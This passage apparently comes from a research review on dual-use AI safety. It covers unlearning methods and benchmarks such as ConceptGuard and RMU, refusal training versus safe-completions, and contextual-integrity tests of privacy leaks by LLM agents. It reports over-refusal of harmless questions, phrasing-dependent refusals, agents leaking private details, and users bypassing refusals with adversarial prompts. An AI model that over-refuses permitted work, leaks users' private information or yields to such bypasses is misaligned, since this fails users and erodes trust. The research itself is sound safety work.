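Zhang and colleagues mapped FLUX.1's attention for individual words to find out whether image models represent the harm at all. The maps highlighted the right objects for ordinary words such as "cotton" and "beer", but for words that named the harm, they didn't highlight the objects that together made the picture harmful. The researchers infer that FLUX.1 draws the parts without understanding what they mean together.

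The maps are weak evidence for this, though it may be true. Unlike "beer", the word "racism" doesn't refer to something with a location. A model could represent a racist meaning in the vector for the whole prompt without linking the word to particular areas of the image. Zhang and colleagues assume, without testing it, that a model that understood the harm would attend to all the objects involved. A better test would be to look for an activity pattern that distinguishes harmful from harmless pictures of the same two objects, then change it and see whether the picture changes.

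Zhang and colleagues also compared pictures in CLIP's vector space. On a two-dimensional map, pictures with both concepts lay between the pictures of each concept alone. The pictures with both concepts were also closer to the prompts that described them than to phrases naming the harm. The researchers take this to mean that harmful combinations are entangled with harmless content, so an edit that removes the combinations will also damage the harmless content.

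The position of these pictures on the map is unsurprising, because a picture of a mosque and a pig has something in common with pictures of each. A detailed description would also be expected to match a picture better than a short label such as "hate speech". Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can make groups appear to overlap when they are separate in the full space. The trained judge works from the output of a frozen CLIP network of a similar kind, and it identifies the two concepts with more than 98% accuracy. Such vectors therefore contain the information needed to find a known pair, even if a map doesn't show it.

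Zhang and colleagues propose that future methods should separate concepts instead of deleting them. They write the aim as

P(A | B) ≈ P(A),

which means that the presence of concept B should not make concept A more likely. This could stop a model from adding a wine bottle to a picture of a child when nobody mentioned one. It would do little about a prompt that requests both. If a model draws each requested concept with an independent probability of 0.98, it still draws both about 96% of the time.

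They also suggest separating harmless concepts from sensitive contexts inside the model, for example by making the activity for "banana" perpendicular to the activity for sexualised textures. That might work for innuendo, where the harmful picture contains something besides a banana and milk. A picture of a child drinking wine has no such extra element, so a method would have to act on the relation between the child and the wine.

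## Removing harmful uses of knowledge and keeping beneficial ones

Erasing all knowledge of computer security from a model would stop it from helping a thief break into a database, but also from helping an administrator protect that database. Kale and Harris used ConceptGuard to test whether existing unlearning methods can remove only the harmful uses of a subject.

### Why unrelated facts make a poor test

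TOFU's forget and retain sets describe different invented authors, so a model can pass by forgetting some of them entirely and remembering the rest. WMDP tests forgetting with hazardous questions and measures what remains mainly with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects. A model that had lost all its knowledge of computer security would score only slightly lower on MMLU. WMDP also checks the subjects closest to the hazardous ones separately, but it doesn't match each harmful use of an idea with a harmless one.

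Thaker and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, pointed out that testing "forget" and "retain" questions separately rewards methods that merely sort questions into those two groups. Some real questions belong to both. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines, since Botox is botulinum toxin, which could also serve as a bioweapon. When Hu, Kale and colleagues joined forget questions to retain questions, or put words from the forget set among the wrong answers to ordinary exam questions, existing methods did much worse than on the original benchmarks.

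*RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the same weakness in RMU. A model unlearned with RMU scored 56.4% on MMLU, but only 29.4% when a WMDP question came before each exam question. Guessing would give about 25%. The model correctly answered chlorophyll when asked what pigment makes plants green, but produced "This is a saaaa" when the question followed a preface that mentioned biosecurity. This is unsurprising given RMU's formula, since hazardous text triggers the disturbance, which then also affects the harmless question. Ling and colleagues' method moves the activations towards those of ordinary text instead of in a random direction. It scored 56.6% on the plain exam and 43.0% after a WMDP question, a smaller but still large drop.

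### Building the pairs

Kale and Harris began with a public collection of prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, and unsafe answers from GPT-3.5. GPT-5 labelled each prompt with a general subject, and two graduate students checked a sample and merged the narrower labels. The researchers left out subjects they considered harmful in every use, such as bioterrorism. GPT-5 then wrote a harmless counterpart to each remaining example, with a question about the same concept and an answer of similar length.

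The result is 2,583 pairs covering 68 concepts. Cybersecurity has 302 pairs, social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access) has 219, and disinformation has 103. In one pair, the harmful request is for a script that steals users' data, and the harmless one is for ways to protect such data on a network. In another, one user wants fake news that spreads a conspiracy theory, and the other wants to know how to recognise it.

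The researchers first trained each model on both halves of every pair, so that it learned to give the harmful answers too. They then applied one of four unlearning methods, with the harmful answers as the forget set and the harmless answers as the retain set. The methods were gradient ascent, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL, which trains a model to match its own predictions after the probability of the harmful tokens has been lowered. All four versions also included some training to preserve the retain set.

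### Contextual separation

Another language model, GPT-5.4, scored the answers from 0 to 1. It judged how harmful the answers to harmful questions were and how helpful the answers to benign questions were. Kale and Harris define contextual separation as

average helpfulness on benign questions − average harmfulness on harmful questions.

Some invented scores illustrate the measure. A model that answers everything might score 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.65 for harmfulness, a separation of 0.05. If unlearning then removes its knowledge of the whole subject, its scores might fall to 0.10 and 0.05. The model now looks very safe, but its separation is still 0.05. A model that blocks only the harmful uses might score 0.70 and 0.05, a separation of 0.65.

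The first two models tie on separation for opposite reasons, so separation is informative only alongside the two underlying scores. Under its instructions, the judge also gives incomprehensible text a low harmfulness score. A model that produces gibberish therefore looks harmless, and the damage shows only in its helpfulness score.

### Four methods on four models

Kale and Harris measured verbatim recall by giving a model the first 64 tokens of a training answer and comparing its continuation with the original. The table shows the overlap in wording for harmful answers, then for benign ones, on three sizes of Qwen-2.5 and on Llama-3.1-8B. A good method would lower the overlap for harmful answers without changing it for benign ones.

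| | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on both | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.55 / 0.66 | 0.57 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.75 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.11 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.02 / 0.05 |
| SimNPO | 0.16 / 0.46 | 0.09 / 0.48 | 0.12 / 0.45 | 0.09 / 0.55 |
| RMU | 0.13 / 0.38 | 0.08 / 0.43 | 0.05 / 0.50 | 0.13 / 0.44 |
| UNDIAL | 0.09 / 0.18 | 0.13 / 0.24 | 0.14 / 0.39 | 0.15 / 0.38 |

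Every method removed most of the harmful recall. Gradient ascent removed nearly as much of the benign recall, which fell from 0.67 to 0.18 on the smallest model. SimNPO and RMU also lost a good deal of benign recall, but kept more than half of it in every case.

The judge's scores matter more, because a model can give a harmful answer in different words. Each cell below shows the helpfulness score minus the harmfulness score, and the resulting separation. Kale and Harris ran the last two comparisons on only two of the models.

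| | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training on the pairs | 0.33 − 0.11 = 0.22 | 0.35 − 0.08 = 0.27 | 0.44 − 0.06 = 0.38 | 0.26 − 0.08 = 0.18 |
| After training on both | 0.52 − 0.65 = −0.13 | 0.66 − 0.58 = 0.08 | 0.71 − 0.54 = 0.17 | 0.59 − 0.65 = −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 − 0.07 = 0.01 | 0.08 − 0.11 = −0.03 | 0.13 − 0.12 = 0.01 | 0.22 − 0.08 = 0.14 |
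| SimNPO | 0.48 − 0.23 = 0.25 | 0.61 − 0.20 = 0.41 | 0.57 − 0.16 = 0.41 | 0.51 − 0.27 = 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.48 − 0.22 = 0.26 | 0.55 − 0.18 = 0.37 | 0.66 − 0.13 = 0.53 | 0.52 − 0.21 = 0.31 |
| UNDIAL | 0.21 − 0.19 = 0.02 | 0.39 − 0.17 = 0.22 | 0.43 − 0.15 = 0.28 | 0.48 − 0.24 = 0.24 |
| Trained on benign answers only | 0.64 − 0.08 = 0.56 | | | 0.67 − 0.05 = 0.62 |
| Trained on benign answers and refusals | 0.42 − 0.08 = 0.34 | | | 0.48 − 0.05 = 0.43 |

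RMU did best on three models and SimNPO on the fourth. RMU's lead is a little surprising, because RMU responds to a text's subject, and the harmful and benign texts in each pair have the same subject. The texts evidently differ enough for the model to treat them differently.

The results are less impressive when compared with the original models, before they were trained on the pairs. On Qwen-2.5-3B, RMU's separation is only 0.04 higher than the original model's. After SimNPO or RMU, every model was at least twice as harmful as it was originally. These methods undid much, but not all, of the harmful training, and their gain in separation over the original models comes entirely from greater helpfulness.

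That gain in helpfulness may be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.26 on harmless questions about protecting data, which is surprisingly low for an ordinary chat model. The researchers cut off answers after 375 tokens, which is enough for the roughly 200-word answers in the training set but not for the longer ones that chat models often write. Training on the pairs may therefore have raised the scores partly by teaching the models to write shorter answers.

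The judge is reasonably reliable, but not for small differences. Its agreement with human raters was poor at first (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). After Kale and Harris rewrote its instructions, agreement on a new sample rose to 0.72. They describe their results both as averages over three runs and as one run per setting, so it is unclear how much chance affects a gap as small as 0.25 versus 0.26.

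### Concepts that separate well

On Qwen-2.5-3B, anonymity and social media were among the three best-separated concepts for all four methods, while robotics and surveillance were always among the worst three. On Llama-3.1-8B, encryption, social engineering and telecommunications were the best three for every method. Automation was among the best three for three methods on Qwen, but among the worst three for every method on Llama.

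Kale and Harris conclude that separation depends more on the concept and the model than on the method. That holds for which concepts separate well, but not for how much separation a developer gets overall. On Qwen-2.5-32B, average separation ranged from 0.01 to 0.53 depending on the method, while RMU's average ranged only from 0.26 to 0.53 across the four models. Replacing gradient ascent with RMU would improve overall separation a lot, but probably wouldn't fix the weakest concepts.

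It is unclear why the models differ. Their internal representations of harmful and benign uses may overlap to different extents. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested this by training models with different amounts of overlap while keeping the data and the unlearning algorithm fixed. With more overlap, unlearning did more damage to knowledge that the model was supposed to keep. The training that created the overlap may have changed other things too, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of overlap.

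A simpler explanation is that harmful and harmless uses of some concepts were easier to tell apart even before unlearning. A question about recognising a scam looks quite unlike a request to write one, but harmless and harmful questions about surveillance may both ask how to track someone. Separation scores for each concept in the original models would help distinguish these explanations.

### Intent that shows in the wording

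A request for a script to steal data reveals what the user wants. In the paired benign request, the user asks for different information, such as how to protect the data. Kale and Harris acknowledge that their benign examples lean towards defence and education, which can make it hard to tell dual use from a plain contrast between attack and defence. A security tester who needs a working attack to check a client's system also has a legitimate purpose, but their request would look much more like the harmful one.

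ConceptGuard therefore tests whether a model responds to how a question is framed, not whether it can infer hidden intent. Failure is more worrying because the question contains the evidence the model needs.

GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 the benign ones, so a method could also learn to suppress GPT-3.5's style. The test questions were drawn from the training answers, so they were not entirely new. Both features should make it easier to separate harmful uses from beneficial ones, which strengthens the evidence that current methods are weak. But they also mean a method with a high score might still fail on questions from another source.

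The results are also limited because Kale and Harris had trained the models to give the harmful answers. Qwen and Llama had presumably learned about fraud and hacking during their original training, but they rarely gave harmful answers before this further training. Unlearning then had to reverse a recent change in behaviour, which a model could do by becoming less likely to answer while keeping its older knowledge.

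*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) argues that removing dangerous knowledge and removing toxic language are different problems, because models represent the two differently. ConceptGuard's targets include a similar mix. Stealing data requires technical knowledge, but almost any language model can invent a false news story, so for false news the only thing to remove is the model's willingness to write it.

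### Refusal training on the same pairs

Refusal training teaches a model to decline some requests and answer others, so it doesn't need to erase anything. To compare it with unlearning, Kale and Harris trained the original Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on the benign answers and on short refusals of every harmful request. Both models separated harmful from beneficial uses better than any unlearning method did, scoring 0.34 and 0.43. They gave far fewer harmful answers than the SimNPO and RMU models but were somewhat less helpful. Models trained only on the benign answers did better still. Adding the refusals did not measurably improve safety, and it lowered helpfulness by about 0.2, probably because the models began to refuse harmless questions.

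The comparison gives refusal training an advantage, as Kale and Harris recognise. The refusal-trained models were trained on refusals of harmful requests closely related to the test requests. They also never learned the harmful answers, whereas the unlearned models had trained on them for ten passes through the data. A fairer test would apply refusal training to the models that had already learned the harmful answers. Without that test, the results show that the pairs can be separated, but not that refusal training is better at repairing a model.

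Users can often get around refusal training with adversarial prompts. Unlearning has the advantage that users can't extract knowledge the model no longer contains, but a method that only hides knowledge, as RMU mostly does, loses this advantage.

### Refusals that depend on phrasing

Larger models with much more safety training still respond inconsistently to intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes two requests to the company's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began with "Tell me how to".

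Yuan and colleagues' alternative is to judge the answer more than the user's apparent intent. During training, each answer earns a reward of

helpfulness × safety,

where both scores lie between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a flat refusal earns little. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, declined to give the currents and resistances in the engineering version but pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

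In a controlled comparison, OpenAI trained two otherwise similar models, one with refusals and one with the new reward. Human reviewers rated 90% of the second model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the first. They found the second model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the first's in 30%. The new reward made the model more helpful without making it less safe, though the safety gain was small.

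Leaving the numbers out is a sensible response to hidden intent, because a model that can't tell a fireworks professional from an attacker has to give both the same answer. But the professional may need those numbers for the job. Under OpenAI's policy, intent still matters when a user states it, so the model should refuse someone who says they want to blow up a building, even if the information is general enough to give anyone else.

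Withholding details also does not work reliably. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu et al., 2026) tested 20 models on benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks. Each ambiguous request came in five wordings with the same meaning. On average, models answered all five safely for 53% of the tasks and all five unsafely for 21%. For the other 25%, safety depended on the wording.

When models gave only a high-level answer to an ambiguous request, 58% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. Only 19% were unsafe when the model turned the request into a safer task and helped with that instead. These percentages don't prove that high-level answers cause more harm, since models may have chosen them for the riskiest requests. The scores also came from an automated grader, which agreed with people much less on ambiguous requests than on clearly benign or malicious ones.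 Still, a high-level answer can explain where a system is weak without giving any instructions.

### Unlearning that takes use into account

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, uses ConceptGuard's benign questions to decide which changes to a model are allowed. The method records the model's activations on these questions and finds a set of perpendicular directions that accounts for 95% of their strength. If the columns of a matrix V are those directions and ΔW is a proposed change to the parameters, the method applies ΔW(I − VVᵀ) instead. For any activation h made up only of the protected directions,

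ΔW(I − VVᵀ)h = 0,

because VVᵀh is h itself. The change can then affect only what lies outside those directions. Within these limits, a form of gradient ascent lowers the probability of hazardous text on computer security.

Ronchetti also measures separation, but defines it as the difference between the share of benign requests and the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. These scores aren't comparable with Kale and Harris's. The table gives each score before and after unlearning.

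| Model | Separation | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.77 → 0.96 | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.69 → 0.77 | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 0.22 → 0.33 | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.01 → 0.00 | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |

Separation rose only in models that already refused some harmful requests. SmolLM3, which almost never refused beforehand, did not start refusing. Ronchetti suggests that making technical answers less likely lets refusals the model has already learned take their place. Hazardous knowledge hardly changed except in Granite, which also lost a great deal of general knowledge. So in the successful cases, the method seems to strengthen refusal training more than it removes knowledge.

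The evidence that the method protects benign uses is also weak, because any response to a benign request counts as a success unless the model refuses. Granite complied with 99.8% of benign requests after losing 20 points on MMLU, and many of those answers may have been poor. The same training without the protected directions also worked fairly well on Qwen3.5-4B. In a separate test, it reduced compliance with harmful requests from 17.9% to 4.2%, while the full method reduced it to 1.5%. Ronchetti didn't compare the method with RMU or NPO.

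*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) brings unlearning even closer to refusal training. Its training examples specify explicitly what the model should forget and how it should respond afterwards, such as with a reasoned refusal instead of gibberish. Like any filter, the model must still recognise the forbidden subject.

Other methods respond to context but not to intent. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) finds that unlearned models often can't use a removed fact even when the user supplies it in the prompt, and proposes an extra training objective to restore this ability. That would help someone summarise a document about an erased subject, but it would also help a thief who pasted in an attack manual.

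*SafeEraser* (2025) comes closer to what dual-use concepts require, although it covers models that answer questions about pictures. After unlearning, these models may refuse harmless requests whose wording resembles the forget set. *SafeEraser* therefore adds 9,600 training examples that pair questions from the forget set with different pictures and normal answers. The same words now appear with both outcomes, so the model has to take the picture into account. A developer could build a similar set for text by placing the same question about login forms after different conversations, some that reveal an attack and others that reveal a repair.

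## Private information that is harmful only in the wrong setting

Private information often looks the same whether or not sharing it does harm. A diagnosis reads the same in a letter to a specialist as in a letter to an employer, whereas a request for help with stealing data usually looks different from a request for help with protecting it. The harm depends on the exchange, and the theory of contextual integrity identifies which facts about the exchange matter.

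### When a flow of information is appropriate

Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) argued that surveillance in public can violate a right to privacy, because each social setting has its own norms about who may gather information and pass it on. Medicine, schools and courts all need to share information about people, and in her account this respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting.

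A complete norm specifies the sender, recipient, subject and type of information, as well as the terms of the flow, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. For example, the subject may have to consent, the recipient may have to keep the information confidential, or a law may require disclosure. The terms can change even when everything else seems the same. A person in the street can see the passers-by who see them, but can't see who is watching through a video camera. If a description leaves out any of the five elements, people tend to make different assumptions about it and disagree about the case.

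Some norms are bad, so Nissenbaum proposes a way to evaluate them. She favours established norms by default, then considers the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. For example, patients who expect their records to reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which can endanger other people's health as well as their own. The purposes of health care can also override a patient's wishes, as when public health officials need to trace an infectious disease. She concedes that established norms may reflect only the interests of the powerful, and hopes that this evaluation would expose such norms.

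"Appropriate" is therefore easier to split into description and evaluation than "cruel", at least where people agree on the norm. Once someone has filled in the five values, anyone can apply the norm without an opinion about privacy, though deciding whether the norm is good still takes evaluation.

### One diagnosis in three letters

Suppose a family doctor's practice uses a language model to draft its letters, and one of its patients, Maria, has epilepsy. The practice receives three requests about her diagnosis.

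| | Neurologist | Employer, first request | Employer, second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The practice | The practice | The practice |
| Subject | Maria | Maria | Maria |
| Information | Epilepsy | Epilepsy | Epilepsy |
| Terms | In confidence, for treatment | Maria hasn't agreed | Maria wants to stop working nights and has asked the practice to explain why |
| Appropriate? | Yes | No | Yes |

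If the model learned the diagnosis from old letters, completely unlearning it would prevent the improper letter but also both proper ones. The unlearned model would therefore handle two of the three requests wrongly, while a model that told everyone would handle only one wrongly. A rule against telling employers would do better, but it would still fail Maria when she needs the practice's support.

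More probably, the practice's software would look up Maria's record and put it in the prompt. The diagnosis might then never have been in the model's parameters, in which case even perfect unlearning would have nothing to remove. The model would still need to determine which letters may mention the diagnosis.

### Using a removed fact when the prompt supplies it

Ideally, a model that has unlearned a fact could still use it when a prompt supplies it, but existing unlearning methods often damage this ability. Peng, Afshar and colleagues call it "contextual utility" in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*. Unlike Kale and Harris's contextual separation, it concerns content that is harmless but protected. For example, a company may have to remove a book chapter from its model, while a user may still legitimately paste that chapter into a prompt.

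The researchers made Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B forget ten of the invented authors in TOFU. They then asked the models about those authors with and without a passage containing the answer. Another language model scored each response 1 if it conveyed the right facts and 0 if it didn't. Its scores matched a human's on 97.5% of 120 responses.

On Gemma-2B-IT, all six unlearning methods reduced contextual utility, by 15.5% to 100%. RMU reduced it almost to zero, as did gradient ascent with or without a retain set. NPO and UNDIAL did the least damage. On Qwen3-8B, UNDIAL did little harm, but the other methods caused losses of 13.4% to 100%. In one example, the prompt stated that an author had grown up in Karachi, but Gemma answered Tokyo after NPO and repeated nonsense syllables after RMU.

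The methods' formulas explain much of this. NPO's penalty on an answer can carry over to prompts that contain the answer, and pasting the forgotten text into the prompt can trigger RMU's disturbance. UNDIAL may have done less damage because it trains the model towards new targets instead of only penalising the old answer.

Peng and colleagues add a third term to the usual two and minimise

−λ_f · L_f + λ_r · L_r + λ_c · C.

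L_f is the loss on the forget set and L_r the loss on the retain set, though each unlearning method has its own version of these terms. The three λs are weights. The new term, C, is the average over the forgotten questions q and their supporting passages c of

KL(p(· | q, c) ‖ p₀(· | q, c)),

where p is the distribution of responses from the model under training and p₀ that from the frozen original. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose that after reading the passage, the original gives "Karachi" a probability of 0.9 and "Tokyo" 0.1, and the unlearned model gives the reverse. The divergence is then 0.9 · ln 9 − 0.1 · ln 9, or about 1.76, and training pushes the model back towards "Karachi". The term doesn't apply when the passage is absent, so the forget term can still make "Karachi" improbable there.

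The term rewards agreement with the original model, although Peng and colleagues describe it as rewarding correct responses. If the original misread a passage, the new model learns to misread it too. Using the original model's responses saves developers from writing correct answers for every passage.

The researchers tested the extra term with three of the methods. The table shows the judge's average scores without the term and then with it. Scores should be low when the passage is absent and high when it is present.

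| Model and method | Passage absent | Passage present |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT, NPO | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B-IT, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B-IT, UNDIAL | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, UNDIAL | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.97 → 0.98 |

On Gemma-2B-IT, average contextual utility rose from 0.54 to 0.98. Three quarters of that gain came from RMU, which had started at zero. General performance hardly changed, except with RMU, where it fell by 0.02 to 0.03.

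Forgetting also changed little on average, but NPO's score without the passage rose by 0.06 on both models. On Gemma, that means the model recalled nearly a third more of the answers it was supposed to forget. These losses are small partly because the researchers tried six values of λ_c and considered only those that kept the score without the passage within 0.06 of the ordinary method's.

The passages in the main test contain the answer almost word for word, so a model can do well by copying. Results were lower when GPT-4o-mini placed the fact inside a longer paragraph, where RMU with the extra term scored 0.61 on Gemma, compared with 0.01 for ordinary RMU. It scored 0.35 when the prompt contained the right answer and five contradictory ones. Some of this drop may occur because confusing passages also trouble the original model. The extra term still helped in all of these tests and on a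 dataset of linked sales contracts between companies.

These results are good evidence that unlearning can depend on one feature of context, whether the prompt contains the fact. Peng and colleagues did not vary the recipient or the terms. If Maria's practice used their method on her diagnosis, the model would no longer recall it from its parameters but would still use it whenever her record was in the prompt. It would therefore use the diagnosis in both the letter to the neurologist and the improper letter to her employer. To stop only the improper letter, the model would have to distinguish proper requests from improper ones.

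### Testing whether a model shares the right things

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023) introduced ConfAIde, an early test of such judgements. At the lowest of its four levels, the model judges how sensitive people would consider a type of information, such as a social security number, without context. Higher levels add context, and the most complex ones require reasoning about what different people know. *PrivacyLens* (2024) tested actions, such as sending a message on a user's behalf after reading private material, as well as answers to questions. Larger models and better prompts did not eliminate leaks. *PrivacyLens* covers only norms common in the United States, a limitation its developers acknowledge.

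According to the summary in *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), models tested on ConfAIde revealed information in situations where people would not, and models tested on PrivacyLens stated norms that they did not always follow when carrying out instructions. A model that answers questions about privacy correctly may therefore still send Maria's employer the wrong letter.

Leaks also add up over time. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes results from CIMemories, a test in which a model performs many tasks with stored facts about a user. GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the same prompt ran five times. Part of this increase is unavoidable because the measure counts whether a fact has ever leaked, and each attempt is another chance to leak it. But the model also leaked different facts when given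 the same prompt repeatedly. When instructed to respect privacy, models shared either everything or nothing.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 265 workplace scenarios. In one kind of case, a scheduling system needs the hours when an employee is busy, 10 to 11, but not the reason, a medical appointment. When a single model had access to all the information, the share of inappropriate items it passed on at least once in three runs was 19.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 40.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 49.5% for Kimi K2.5. Fable gathered 98.7% of the facts it needed, compared with 90.6% for Astra.

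The violation rate depended heavily on the type of information. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on only 0.2% of personal facts that had nothing to do with the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a useful fact. The rate was highest, at 42.9%, for facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision, though including such a fact may be poor reasoning more than a breach of privacy. The researchers also counted what the model collected before making its decision, so not every violation would have reached an outsider. The result for attached details is still a serious problem, because the task needed only the useful fact and the model often failed to separate the two. In a further test on one type of task, the researchers supplied the useful fact without the private detail and added a privacy cue to each item. Violations fell substantially, but someone had already made the judgement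 that the model was supposed to make.

Sometimes the model lacks the facts it needs. In *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, Yi and colleagues (2025) used models' explanations of their decisions to find what was unclear about a situation, then clarified it. This improved precision by up to 13.3% and recall by up to 22.3%. The gains fit Nissenbaum's view that a case remains ambiguous until someone specifies all five parts of an information flow.

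### Training models to share selectively

Researchers have trained models to make these judgements. The three main methods teach a model what to do with information in its prompt. None of them uses unlearning or tries to remove anything from the model's parameters.

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, prompted models to reason about each detail before answering, then trained them with rewards, a method they call CI-RL. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) gives the reward for a correctly formatted answer as

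(required keywords present ÷ all required keywords) − (restricted keywords present ÷ all restricted keywords).

For a party booking, the required details might be a name, a date and the number of guests, while the restricted details might be the customer's finances and medical history. An answer with all the required details and half the restricted ones scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Revealing everything or revealing nothing scores 0. Because the reward only matches keywords, an answer that hints at an illness without using the listed word is not penalized. GPT-4 wrote the examples and chose which details were restricted, so the model learns GPT-4's version of the norms.

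*It Takes Two* (2026) starts from a condition that closely resembles the usual standard for unlearning. Let T be the task, A the information that the model should use and D the information that it should not disclose. Ideally,

π(answer | A, D, T) = π(answer | A, T),

where π is the model's distribution of answers. In other words, the model should respond as if the prompt had never contained D. Unlearning makes a similar demand about training data, but here the model keeps D available, and the same fact may belong in A for the next task.

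Training directly towards this condition protected restricted information but made the model much less useful, because a model can leave out D without learning how to use A. The paper's method, SELFCI, instead has the model give reasons for including or withholding each item. It then creates two teachers from the same model, one given the reasons for including items and the other given the reasons for withholding them, and trains the model to stay close to both.

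Tamber and colleagues based their norms on 3,516 judgements from 599 annotators, who compared pairs of responses and marked what each one leaked or left out. During training, they gave these judgements to a language model, which used them to score new responses to the same prompts. Annotators agreed about leaks 78% of the time, so the norms were sometimes in dispute.

| Method | Model | Measure | Before → after |
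|---|---|---|---|
| CI-RL | Qwen2.5-7B | Answers with all required and no restricted details | 29.7% → 48.4% |
| SELFCI | Qwen2.5-7B | The same, in a separate run | 23.3% → 53.4% |
| SELFCI | Qwen2.5-7B | Leaks on PrivacyLens | 46.9% → 36.3% |
| PrivacyAlign | Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | Responses that neither leak nor leave out needed facts | 19.1% → 32.6% |

All three methods helped, but about half to two thirds of answers still failed on the combined measures. In SELFCI's comparison, CI-RL reached 43.3% on the first measure and leaked in 40.0% of PrivacyLens cases. SELFCI's gains there didn't extend to every model. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct leaked slightly more after training, although it became much more helpful. SELFCI did better on CIMemories, where less than 5% of facts had leaked at least once after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the same model without the training.

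PrivacyAlign's test includes only scenarios in which models had already leaked information, so its rates are probably worse than those in ordinary use. GPT-5.5, without this training, gave a fully acceptable response 63.2% of the time. The trained Nemotron model also did badly on PiSAs, where it shared 76.2% of the inappropriate items, about three times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol is a much stronger model, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the training helped Nemotron.

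Filters outside the model had the lowest violation rates in that comparison. One filter, PrivacyChecker, reduced violations to about 6% but let through only 77.9% of the needed facts, compared with 97.0% for Sol without a filter. Dividing the information among several agents also reduced violations but left some agents without facts they needed.

Further training can also make a model worse at these judgements. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that harmless training, such as training a model to be more helpful, can break its ability to judge what to share. One such model brought up a user's inheritance dispute in a visa application. Unlearning is also further training, so a developer who removes one private fact should check whether the model has become more likely to share facts from its prompts in the wrong setting.

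## Whether models can tell a harmful case from its harmless twin

A model has to tell the two letters apart to send Maria's diagnosis to her neurologist and keep it from her employer. Erasure also requires this distinction, because a developer can't remove harmful cases and keep harmless ones unless a person, a detector or a pattern in the model's activations separates them. The most informative tests of this ability use pairs of cases that differ in one part, so that no single word or object reveals the harm.

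### Memes with a new picture or caption

Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), then at Facebook, built such a test in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*. They illustrate it with the caption "love the way you smell today", which is pleasant over a picture of roses but mean over a picture of a skunk. Changing the caption to a description of how skunks smell makes the skunk meme harmless. The hateful memes in the dataset attack people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability. For each one, annotators looked for a small change to the picture or the caption that made it harmless. They discarded memes with slurs, since a slur is recognizably hateful without the picture.

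Trained annotators classified 84.7% of the test memes correctly. The best model at the time reached 69.5%. A model given only the captions reached 62.8%, and models given only the pictures reached about 53%, barely better than chance.

Harmless twins make it harder, but not impossible, to classify memes from the picture or the caption alone. In the test set, 50% of the memes are hateful, 20% are harmless twins with a new picture, 20% are harmless twins with a new caption, and 10% are unrelated harmless memes. A program that ignored the pictures and flagged every caption found in a hateful meme would be wrong only about the twins with a new picture, so it would score 80%. In practice, a program wouldn't have a list of those captions, but it could learn clues. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) notes that annotators made most hateful memes harmless with captions that just describe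 the picture, so a program could learn to treat plain descriptions as harmless. A stricter test would give credit for a meme only when the program also classifies its twins correctly.

Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) controlled for more of these clues in *FBHM*. They made 500 memes that use 25 devices, such as sarcasm and visual metaphor, and produced ten versions of each that differ only in the group shown. Models that did well on the older memes fell to near chance on the new ones. Without training on the new memes, open models scored about 46 out of 100 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the hateful and harmless classes. A coin toss would score about 49.

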